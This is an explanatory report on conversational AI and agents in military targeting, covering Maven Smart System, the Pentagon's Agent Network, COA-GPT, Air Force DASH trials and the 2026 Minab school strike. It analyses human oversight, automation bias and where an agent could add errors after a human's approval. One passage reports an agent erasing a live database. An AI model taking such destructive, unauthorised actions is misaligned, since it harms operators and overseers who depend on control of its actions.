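# Risks of commanding military systems through conversational AI

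## Where a language model sits between an operator and a weapon

A language interface uses a language model to turn typed or spoken words into queries or commands for another system, and to turn that system's output back into words. Armed forces are adding such interfaces to systems that find targets, plan strikes and steer drones, so that operators can write or say what they want instead of using menus and map screens. How much an interface can affect an attack depends on where it sits in a chain of decisions that long predates language models.

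That chain is part of command and control (C2), the people, procedures and systems by which a commander directs forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) divides it into five questions: who commands, which forces, when, where, and how decisions reach the units that carry them out. *Command and Control Terms of Reference*, from the US Air Force's Air University, defines command as the lawful authority to assign missions to subordinates, and control as the communication that conveys a commander's decisions and intent. A language interface belongs to control. It has no authority of its own, but orders and reports pass through it and can change on the way.

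### One ordinary strike

Suppose a surveillance drone films a truck-mounted rocket launcher under some trees near a village. US forces call the handling of an unplanned target like this dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, staff have time to put the target into a plan or the schedule of air missions. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These steps form a targeting cycle, which includes identifying and approving a possible target before striking it.

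Some decisions come before the drone takes off. The joint force commander, who leads all the services' forces in the operation, sets objectives and priorities. Rules of engagement limit when and how those forces may fight. Staff at the air operations centre, the air commander's headquarters, plan where to point the sensors.

To *find* the launcher, analysts watching the video judge that it meets the centre's criteria for a possible target and nominate it for a closer look. To *fix* it, they need its exact position and identity. They try to establish whether the vehicle is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type it is and, where possible, what its crew intends. This may mean pulling a second surveillance aircraft off its planned work. The centre's combat operations staff can often make that decision, but sometimes the air commander has to. The launcher now appears on the C2 screen as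 a track, a detected object that the system follows and labels with a number. To *track* it, the staff keep sensors on it continuously. If they lose it, they have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again first.

The step called *target* is often the longest. Combat operations staff check the launcher against the no-strike list, the restricted target list, the rules of engagement and the law of war. They estimate the harm to civilians, match the available aircraft and weapons to the effect they want, and draw up options. Military lawyers advise on the law and on how to interpret the rules of engagement. The decision belongs to whoever holds engagement authority, the power to approve using a weapon against a particular target. For urgent targets, the joint force commander can delegate that power to the air commander, who can pass it down to the director of the operations centre or the chief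 of its combat operations division. Certain sensitive targets need approval from someone above the joint force commander.

To *engage*, staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the operator of the chosen weapon. The U.S. Air Force expects the operator to receive and understand the order. The operator then releases the weapon. To *assess* the result, staff use new sensor data from the site to recommend whether to strike again.

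The whole process may take only minutes, and its steps can overlap. The crew of an armed drone, for example, may find and fix a target at nearly the same moment. Even so, an analyst, an operations officer, a lawyer, the holder of engagement authority and a weapon operator have each made a judgement, mostly based on what someone else handed over. A language interface can be placed at any of those handovers.

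### Menus, map clicks and switches

Before language models, operators instructed the machines in this chain through controls with a small, fixed set of meanings. *Human Factors of UAVs*, a review of how people operate drones, describes some systems in which the operator picked settings from a computer menu or turned a rotary dial, and others in which an autopilot flew to coordinates the crew had programmed in advance. In *Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse*, Cantwell (2021), then commander of NATO's surveillance-drone force, describes flying the RQ-4D Phoenix by keyboard, mouse clicks and waypoints, the points on a map that an aircraft visits in turn. The aircraft manages its own speed, turns and climbs but otherwise follows its program exactly. Cantwell gives the example of a crew that programs it to circle for three hours if the data link fails, when it has fuel for only two,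 and the aircraft circles until its engine stops.

Headquarters and units also exchange formatted messages. Data links such as Link 16, a military radio network, send a target's type, identification and location between command posts so that they all have the same information. Fire control on older US missile ships relied on physical switches. An operator could start the launching process by closing a key on the weapons direction system or turning a switch on a panel at the launcher. Later warships used computer consoles, which left an exact record of operators' actions. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, the Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* used the ship's recordings, from which analysts could reconstruct every "button action" by certain console operators.

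A button has one meaning, which its designers set in advance, so the operator must translate a goal into the right sequence of settings. *Chat with UAV* (2025) justifies its language interface for drones on the grounds that the older method requires users to turn real tasks into code, which many cannot do. A language interface moves that translation from the operator to the software.

### Language models, tool calls and agents

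A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that produces text in reply to text. It calculates which tokens (words or fragments of words) are likely to follow the text so far, adds one, and repeats until the reply is complete. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, contrasts language models with computer vision, the software that labels vehicles in drone video. Developers often train a vision system on specialised data for one task, but they train language models on web pages, books, computer code and much else, which makes them far more general.

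A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to move a drone. It sends that software a tool call, which is a command in a fixed format with named fields such as target, place and time. A developer gives the model a list of available commands, called tools, with a description of each one. The model can then reply with a line that names a tool and fills in its fields, instead of writing a sentence for the operator. The other software reads that line and either executes or rejects it. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a system of this kind built for small drones. The system's list has 98 tools and runs to about 22,000 tokens, which the software includes with every request to the model. The model can only request a tool; a separate program makes the call, and a safety layer can block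 it.

An agent is a language model that carries out several steps towards a goal by using other software. A program runs the model in a loop. It passes the operator's request to the model, executes the tool calls the model returns, feeds the results back as text, and continues until the model signals that the job is finished. Many drone interfaces have no such loop. In 12 of the 22 earlier systems that Ramos Silva and Burke surveyed, the model writes a program, a mission file or a parsed instruction once and then plays no further part. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes one such use, in which a model given a description of a drone's commands can convert "survey the perimeter at 20 m" into waypoints. The difference matters when something unexpected happens in flight, because only an agent receives the new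 information and can respond to it.

### The path of one harmless request

An operator says into a headset, "Send the surveillance drone to Mill Bridge and hold at a hundred metres." The drone carries a camera but no weapon.

Speech-recognition software turns the operator's speech into text. A program then sends the language model that text, the list of tools, any standing instructions and the conversation so far.

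The model then interprets the sentence, which is ambiguous in several ways. Two drones may be in the air, the map may show more than one Mill Bridge, and a hundred metres could mean above the river or above sea level. An agent can resolve some of this by first calling other tools, such as a map service to get the bridge's coordinates or a status query to get each drone's position. It can also ask the operator. The model fills in whatever is still unclear, because a tool call needs a value in each field.

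The resulting command is short. Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks* gives a sample reconnaissance task for Lattice, the US company's military command-and-control platform. The task consists of a latitude of 37.7749, a longitude of -122.4194, an altitude of 100 metres, a description, the task's author and the vehicle that is to perform it. The altitude is measured from the ellipsoid, the smooth mathematical surface that satellite navigation uses to represent the earth, rather than from the river or, strictly, sea level. Before sending the task, a developer's program can compare the data with a published template, which catches a command in the wrong form but would not catch correctly formatted coordinates for the wrong bridge.

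Other checks apply to a command's content. The server that Ramos Silva and Burke built compares a command with the aircraft's current state and the zone in which it may fly, and it holds critical commands until it receives confirmation. Our request passes these checks, and the server translates it into the drone's message standard. The autopilot acknowledges the message and flies the aircraft. It corrects the drone's balance hundreds of times a second without the language model, which works on a scale of seconds, so the drone stays in the air even if the connection to the model fails.

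Reports travel back along the same route. The drone sends its position, battery level and flight mode. Anduril's *Integrate an agent* explains that a vehicle in Lattice listens for tasks assigned to it, executes them and reports progress. The task's status changes from sent to received by the machine to executing, and Anduril's *Tasks overview* lists two possible final statuses, success and failure. The language model turns these data into a sentence such as "The drone is holding over Mill Bridge at 100 metres."

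The reply the operator has now received repeats much of what he or she said, and it would be identical if the model had picked the wrong Mill Bridge. An operator who checked the map or the camera picture would see the mistake. In Lattice, an operator can cancel a task immediately if the platform has not yet sent it to the vehicle. After that, the vehicle's own software has to handle a cancellation request.

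### Answering, recommending and tasking

Moving the drone was tasking, since the words set a machine in motion. Operators also use language interfaces to query data and to get recommendations for targets or plans. The effects of a mistake and the people who can catch it differ across these three uses.

The model's first role is answering questions. An analyst types, "Which vehicles have crossed Mill Bridge since six?" and the model queries a database and writes a summary. If the summary is wrong, the analyst has a false belief, but the model has not moved any forces or weapons. The analyst can check the summary against the records. This works well for catching a vehicle the model invented but badly for catching one it left out, because an omission gives the analyst nothing to look up. The harm comes later, when the summary reaches staff who are trying to fix a target's location and may never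 see the records.

Recommending goes further than answering, because the output is a proposed decision. Software that does either but leaves the decision to a person is called a decision-support system. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, commanders want such systems because they must combine a lot of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions. A policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describes an imagined case. The software merges intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft already on station. The revised plan uses a weapon with a larger blast radius,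 so the commander and a military lawyer weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

A mistake in that process could be a wrong ranking, an underestimate of harm or a missing option. Several people could still catch it before a weapon is used, but they would have to check the images and intercepts behind the list in the minutes they have. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output or overlook its omissions without adequate checking, makes them less likely to catch it.

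In tasking, the model's tool call starts the action. The misreading of "Mill Bridge" that would have given an analyst a wrong summary now sends an aircraft to the wrong place. The operator can catch the error before the command is sent, if the screen shows the coordinates and waits for approval, or can cancel the task during the flight. With a camera drone, the error wastes some fuel and a few minutes. If the command releases a weapon, the operator may be unable to correct the error after release. If the interface is connected to an orchestrator, software that turns one operator's order into coordinated tasks for several uncrewed vehicles, a single misreading can affect all of them.

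Engineers can enforce the line between answering and tasking by limiting which tools the model may call. Ramos Silva and Burke sort their tools into tiers, so a user with read-only access can watch a mission but not command it. No comparable line separates answering from recommending, since both produce text. A busy officer who asks "Which launcher is closest to our troops?" is asking for a fact, but may well treat the reply as advice on what to hit. A single program can also support all three uses. In Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting software, a user can select a detected target, compare the aircraft that could strike it and order the strike, according to CSIS.

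An interface can therefore shape an attack without any authority to fire. In the example of the launcher under the trees, a commander approved the strike and a weapon operator carried it out. If a language model had written the summary saying the road was empty, ranked this launcher above another and proposed the weapon, both people would still have made their decisions, but within limits that the software had helped to set. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision-support systems in general structure the choice before the human arrives at it. Human staff do this too. In the Air Force's procedure, whoever approves the strike chooses among options that the combat operations staff have formulated. With a language interface, software takes over part of that preparation, and the person who approves the strike may not be able to tell which part.

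Even the request to watch Mill Bridge has this kind of influence. While a drone holds over the bridge, it is not filming the next valley, and a launcher there will not become a track unless another sensor sees it.

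## Chat and agents in targeting and planning systems

The US armed forces now do much of the preparation for a strike on a single map screen in Maven Smart System. The data company Palantir builds the system, which grew out of a programme the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Maven is in service at every combatant command, the type of headquarters that runs US operations in a region, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who counted about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. The next month, the Marine Corps told units at every level to give accounts to their authorised personnel, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

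### What Maven's vision and language models each do

Maven is useful first of all because it combines data that analysts used to look up in several disconnected systems, sometimes on paper printouts. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to CSIS. They include drone video, satellite images, troop records and supply data. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

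Different software handles different parts of targeting, although public accounts tend to credit "AI" with all of it. Vision models search live drone and satellite imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. A ranking program then proposes aircraft or other weapons, which the user compares by time to strike, distance and fuel before ordering the strike. The same screen shows the strike's effects.

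Ranking aircraft by distance and fuel is arithmetic, so nothing in this sequence needs a language model. CSIS's description of the Pentagon's demonstrations also includes no step for checking the no-strike list, estimating civilian harm or getting a lawyer's advice, all of which Air Force procedure still requires. The demonstrations don't make clear whether Maven's users do these checks on the same screen or somewhere else while the order is pending.

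Maven gets its language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), and they work mostly with text. AIP lets a user ask questions about uploaded documents or set up an assistant with access to the organisation's data and software. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, described a larger role. He said language models can find patterns over time in thousands of the vision models' detections, and can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action (alternative plans). The operator sees a written answer or a proposed plan.

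This division of labour affects who can catch a mistake. If a vision model labels a tractor as a rocket launcher, an analyst who looks at the picture can see the error. A language model that summarises a week of detections may have only the labels. In that case, the summary lists the tractor as a launcher, and the officer reading it has no picture to check.

It also makes the claims about Maven's speed hard to interpret. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but the figures came without a published test. A better-documented comparison comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with a targeting cell of about 20 people and matched the performance of a cell in the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Sensors, networks and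 software improved in the two decades between the two cells, so the comparison measures the whole platform and the technology around it and cannot show what a language model contributes. The same is true of the Pentagon's statement that Maven helped US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Neither the comparison nor the statement includes how many of the targets were correct.

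Most public information about the chat itself comes from Palantir. In a 2023 company video, which Vice reported on at the time, an operator uses a chatbot to send a drone on reconnaissance, generate several plans of attack and organise the jamming of enemy communications. The scenario was fictional, and CSIS treats it as an illustration of features that Palantir planned to build. In a March 2026 blog post, Palantir described an AIP agent that receives drone detections and recommends next steps. CSIS also relied on unpublished Palantir documents for its list of language-model tools. These sources show what the company offers, but they include no error rates or data on how often officers use the chat when choosing targets.

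The model behind the chat can also change. Anthropic's Claude powered Maven's language tools until at least early 2026, when the Pentagon ordered its removal in a dispute over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in August. Palantir describes its software as compatible with many models. This compatibility protects the Pentagon from dependence on one supplier, but testing the interface with one model gives little evidence of how reliable it will be with the next.

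NATO completed its purchase of MSS NATO, a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, in March 2025. By March 2026 it had installed the software at its supreme headquarters in Belgium and at a joint command in the Netherlands, according to Rozouvan, in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*. A third command, in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to receive it that spring. NATO's press release credits "large language models (LLMs)" and machine learning together with improving targeting, planning and the speed of decisions, which makes it impossible to tell which model does what. A year after the purchase, Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, was more cautious: "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

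### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced a system of AI agents that, unlike Maven's chat, does not need an analyst to ask it a question. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are building the system with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The Pentagon intends to embed the agents in command-and-control systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

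Agent Network is somewhere between a trial and a system in service. The office in charge is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November. The office planned to deploy "initial targeting agents within the first year". The Pentagon promises rigorous testing throughout development and fielding but has not released any results.

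The Pentagon says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. If accurate, this rules out the most alarming possibility, a language model that picks a target and attacks it without anyone's approval, but it leaves many other questions open.

The meaning of "select" is unclear. An agent that scans thousands of reports and presents a few options has already done some of the selecting, which is the analysts' job in the Air Force's find step. The Pentagon does not say whether an analyst still checks each nomination before a commander sees it, or whether the commander can see what the agents discarded.

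The word "autonomously" in the Pentagon's statement also matters. The Department of War (2026) strategy that created the project gives its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is another name for the targeting cycle, and its execution includes the order to the weapon operator. If a commander clicked "approve" and an agent then wrote the tool calls that assign the aircraft, the weapon and the coordinates, the Pentagon's statement would still be true, because a person chose to strike. But the agent could introduce an error after the last human decision.

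The statement also does not cover actions short of a strike, such as moving the surveillance drones that later tracks depend on. The Pentagon has not said which tools its agents may call. A list of those tools would reveal more about human control than any general assurance.

Outside experts disagree about how much the agents can do. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model does only a limited amount of computation per token and must therefore fail on tasks that need more computation than its tokens allow. The argument is weaker against agents than against a model on its own, since an agent can hand a route or fuel calculation to ordinary software. Illia Pashkov, who runs a technology company and edits a publication about agents, told Defense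 One that such systems had done weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. But Pashkov worried about supervision, saying that one company's agent had erased a live database and that agents cannot tell when they are going wrong unless somebody has set them up carefully.

### The agents that staff build for themselves

A Pentagon security official unconnected with Agent Network told Defense One that governing every agent in the department would be nearly impossible. That is plausible given how many agents exist on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's office AI platform. By mid-April 2026, less than five weeks after an agent-building tool became available there, personnel had made more than 103,000 agents and used them in 1.1 million sessions (each a single use of one agent by one person), or about eleven sessions per agent, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In June, the CDAO (2026) referred to "hundreds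 of thousands" of agents.

GenAI.mil is used for unclassified material such as contracts, personnel files and travel forms, not for targeting. It offers Google's Gemini and, since 31 August, ChatGPT and Grok. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, reports 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million. GenAI.mil is indirectly relevant to targeting because many of the officers who will see Agent Network's options have already learned what to expect from a chatbot by using one for paperwork, where a wrong answer does little harm.

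### COA-GPT and the limits of typed intent

Palantir has published demonstrations of its language tools. The US Army Research Laboratory has published a method, the prompts and a score for one of its own, COA-GPT, a research testbed that drafts courses of action. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built the original version on GPT-4 Turbo, a model that is now several generations old.

The user gives the software an objective, a description of the terrain and a list of every known unit with its type, number and position. The researchers' standing instructions add short extracts from military doctrine, such as the forms an attack can take. For each plan, the model writes a name, a summary and a command for every friendly unit. It can order a unit either to move to a point and attack whatever is on the way, or to engage a particular enemy unit. The user sees the plan as arrows on a map, types corrections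 and approves a final version. Other software then translates the commands into moves in a simulation. A command can be correctly formatted and still identify the wrong unit. In the template that the researchers gave the model, the sample command for an aviation unit has an infantry unit's identification number.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*. A friendly force of 16 units had to cross a river by its bridges and destroy 17 enemy units, most of which held fixed positions. A side earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat across a bridge and each of its own units destroyed. The researchers ran 50 simulations for each version of the software. With text alone and no human corrections, COA-GPT outscored earlier AI systems on average. Two rounds of corrections raised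 the scores and made them more consistent. The best version's average score was 3.4% below a human expert's.

Despite that small gap, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, even after human corrections, while the expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemies. In the score, one destroyed enemy offsets one lost friendly unit, so a plan that loses many friendly units can still do well. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT lost more units because it issued one command per unit at the start, whereas the expert and the other AI systems could adjust throughout the battle. This is plausible, but it also means that the experiment compared a fixed plan with live play rather than the software's planning with a person's.

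The speed claim needs similar care because the study did not time a human staff on the same problem. COA-GPT produced a plan in seconds and a final version, with human corrections, in a few minutes. The study compared these times with the long training that earlier AI systems needed.

The corrections show that typed orders are an awkward way to specify where units should go. In one, a person told the model to send only the scout unit to "Bridge Bobcat (x: 75 y: 26)", split the remaining ground forces into two groups, and move them "using the attack_move command". The person had to supply map coordinates and the software's own name for an action, which is close to the programming that a language interface is supposed to make unnecessary.

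By July 2026 the laboratory had added drawing as another way to convey intent. At Project Convergence, a large Army experiment in California, leaders at several levels could direct COA-GPT's agents by drawing on a shared map. The reason, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), is that the program's manager, Amar Marathe, regards communicating intent clearly to machines, across a team of soldiers and systems in different places, as a major scientific hurdle. A line drawn across a bridge shows everyone who shares the map which bridge the commander means. But commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, consists largely of things a line cannot convey, such as why the crossing matters and when to abandon it. Drawing therefore supplements words. The Army, which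 developed COA-GPT, says the system could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but gives no measurements from the exercise.

### What the Air Force measured

The US Air Force has compared planning software with people in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams get about two weeks in Las Vegas to build a tool for one step in command and control. Air battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who match aircraft and weapons to tasks during a fight, then work through simulated problems with and without the tool. All the results come from the Air Force. Its accounts do not name the companies or identify which tools contained language models, so the figures apply to AI planning aids in general.

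DASH 2, an Air Force experiment in July 2025, tested software that helped battle managers choose a weapon for an identified target. The software took in battlefield data and returned a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose from the list. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That is 120 times faster for the set, or 400 times faster per plan. But DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said recommendations came sixteen times faster. The Air Force has not explained the difference. All of these figures support the claim that the software was much faster, but none is reliable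 enough to calculate how much time a commander would save.

Quality is harder to judge. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an Air Force public affairs account by Henley, rates the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of the plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as a failure to account for the right sensor in particular weather, so catching them takes expertise. About 70% of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, although the Air Force believes one correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

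Software that has the same error rate as a person but produces thirty times as many options also produces thirty times as many bad ones. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70% validity, 90 of those 300 would be unusable. No battle manager can read 300 options in three minutes, so the quality of the ranking matters more than the average quality of the list. The Air Force has not published how often the top-ranked option was good.

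DASH 3, in September 2025, produced the most favourable result. The task was to generate complete courses of action, and American, British and Canadian operators took part. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people needed about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable, while the best software worked up to 90% faster and 97% of its plans were viable. Observers saw no hallucinations, the invented facts that language models sometimes produce.

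Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, but the people forgot parts of it under time pressure. The company behind the 97% result had adjusted every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative documents beforehand so that its software could use them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

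The 48% figure for humans therefore comes from people working on unfamiliar problems with unfamiliar data, and an experienced staff at its usual work might do far better. The 97% is the best tool's score, and the Air Force has not published scores for the others. In DASH 3, human organisers announced weather-related airfield closures and delays by hand because the simulation could not fully include weather. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether developers had fixed the kind of weather-related mistake that Claude described after DASH 2. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an American participant who began as a sceptic, described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions" and valued them as a starting point. This is a more modest view of the benefit than one would get from the headline figures, and probably a more realistic one.

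In May 2026 the Air Force linked a tool that identified objects, another that matched weapons to them and a third that generated courses of action, using software from its research laboratory to pass data between them. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier a team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and that there was now time for five or six, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Some of that gain may have come from a week's practice.

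Joining tools also compounds their errors. If each of three steps were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, the chain would be right about 91% of the time. At 70% per step, it would be right about a third of the time. A battle manager who checks the result of each step can stop an error from spreading, but checking takes up some of the time the software saves. Ohlund reported faster decisions and said analysis was continuing. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, another Air Force account, describes software that measured each run in real time and showed the results to the companies and operators. It gives no figures for speed or error.

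## What is known of language models in the 2026 strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Anthropic's Claude was the language model inside Maven at the time, and US forces used Maven heavily in Operation Epic Fury, their part of the campaign. This does not establish that Claude chose targets. Accounts of what it did differ, and most come from unnamed sources in news reports.

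### What Claude reportedly did

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) makes the broadest claim, that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It cites a Washington Post report of 4 March. Common Dreams, a news site, summarises the same report more narrowly, saying that Maven, which contains Claude, helped commanders select 1,000 targets. Maven also contains vision models and a ranking program, so the narrower wording does not specify which software proposed the targets.

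Two weeks after the Post's report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) described a smaller role for Claude. Drawing on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, Albergotti wrote that Claude scans and summarises documents and that Maven takes in the results. Maven itself can suggest targets and help staff decide how to hit them. According to the article, language models were still far from being able to make targeting decisions.

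The two versions may both be accurate. If Claude summarised the intelligence on each possible target and staff used the summaries to decide which to strike first, one reporter could say that it helped to prioritise targets and another that it only summarised documents. Claude could also have been used for work unrelated to targets. According to CSIS, Maven's language tools include a library of the policies on sharing intelligence with allies.

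Officials have spoken about AI in general. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in a video statement on 11 March that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data (Newswav). The next day, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Palantir conference that Maven had generated courses of action for US strike units, including which munitions to use (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). In May, Stanley told Congress how much Maven and a Pentagon data platform had contributed to the campaign, without mentioning Claude (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026).

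An Anthropic official said the company had not validated the model for compiling target lists and had no way of knowing how the military was using it, according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*. The company learned only afterwards that planners had used its tools for the January raid into Venezuela. The headline of NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* suggests that Congress did not know either.

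### A thousand targets in a day

Accounts agree that US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but differ on how unusual that was. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If they are right, US forces may have hit several hundred targets a day in 2003 without Maven, which makes a tenfold increase hard to believe unless CSIS is measuring something else.

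The total of 13,000 over 38 days averages about 340 a day, so the opening day's count was roughly three times that. Stanley gives the total as targets, while Kane and Chaudhry give it as strikes. These are different measures, because some targets take several strikes.

Claims about time saved vary even more. In a single written statement, Stanley says that the software cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and that it cut the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. He does not define when either period starts or ends. Cooper said that AI turns processes of hours or days into seconds. Retrieving a file can take seconds, but checking that a building is still used as the file describes takes longer, unless someone has already done the work.

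The strike rate of one thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, does not show how long or how carefully anyone checked a given target. Many reviewers can work at once, and much of the work predated the war. Albergotti's sources describe a list of fixed Iranian targets that the US had compiled over decades and that military lawyers had scrutinised. Reviewers would normally check such targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The best-documented failure of the campaign involved a fixed target.

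### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the time as about 10:45. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children. Other reports put the death toll higher, at at least 165 (Michigan Public, 2026), at least 175 (The Intercept, 2026), and about 180 (*Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

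The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. US databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. By 2017, according to Torpey, builders appear to have finished the walls and separate entrances that cut the school off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

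President Trump blamed Iran, but on 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. An official told The Intercept that the strike was a "targeting error" and that the military, using long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency, had mistaken the school for part of the base. Reuters (2026) also cited two sources who pointed to outdated targeting data.

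The Pentagon then gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command held on to it, according to CNN reporting carried by the television station KEYT. Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July the Associated Press (2026) found that there was still no final accounting, although a US official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

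The fullest account of the inquiry is a Bloomberg investigation of 18 September, which Torpey summarises. Officials involved in the unreleased review described bad intelligence, old satellite imagery and too much reliance on Maven. The Pentagon said the strike remained under investigation and declined further comment.

In the same week, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission held that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective, and that this failure "went beyond mere negligence". The duty to verify would apply whether a person or a program had proposed the target. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued similarly in March that the reported use of outdated intelligence was a failure to take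 all feasible precautions.

### Where the error came from

No public evidence links the error to Claude or any other language model. The evidence that old data caused it is much stronger, since several news organisations reported this from their own sources and the satellite images support it.

The evidence also suggests that people could have corrected the data. One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the notes never reached the people who planned the strike. No one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the launch. Those teams had shrunk by about 90% across the department, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources added that the pace of the opening assault left less time for further confirmation.

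Maven's role is less clear. Staff entered the Minab site into it along with other candidates, and it recommended the site as a target for the first day. The officials said some users expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. The company later added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies.

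Another report may conflict with this one. In July three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that platform is separate from Maven, both reports can be true, since officials could have dismissed warnings in one program while staff assumed that the other would warn them. If the two are the same or share their alerts, the reports conflict, because officials could hardly have overridden a warning that never appeared. The unreleased review may well resolve this.

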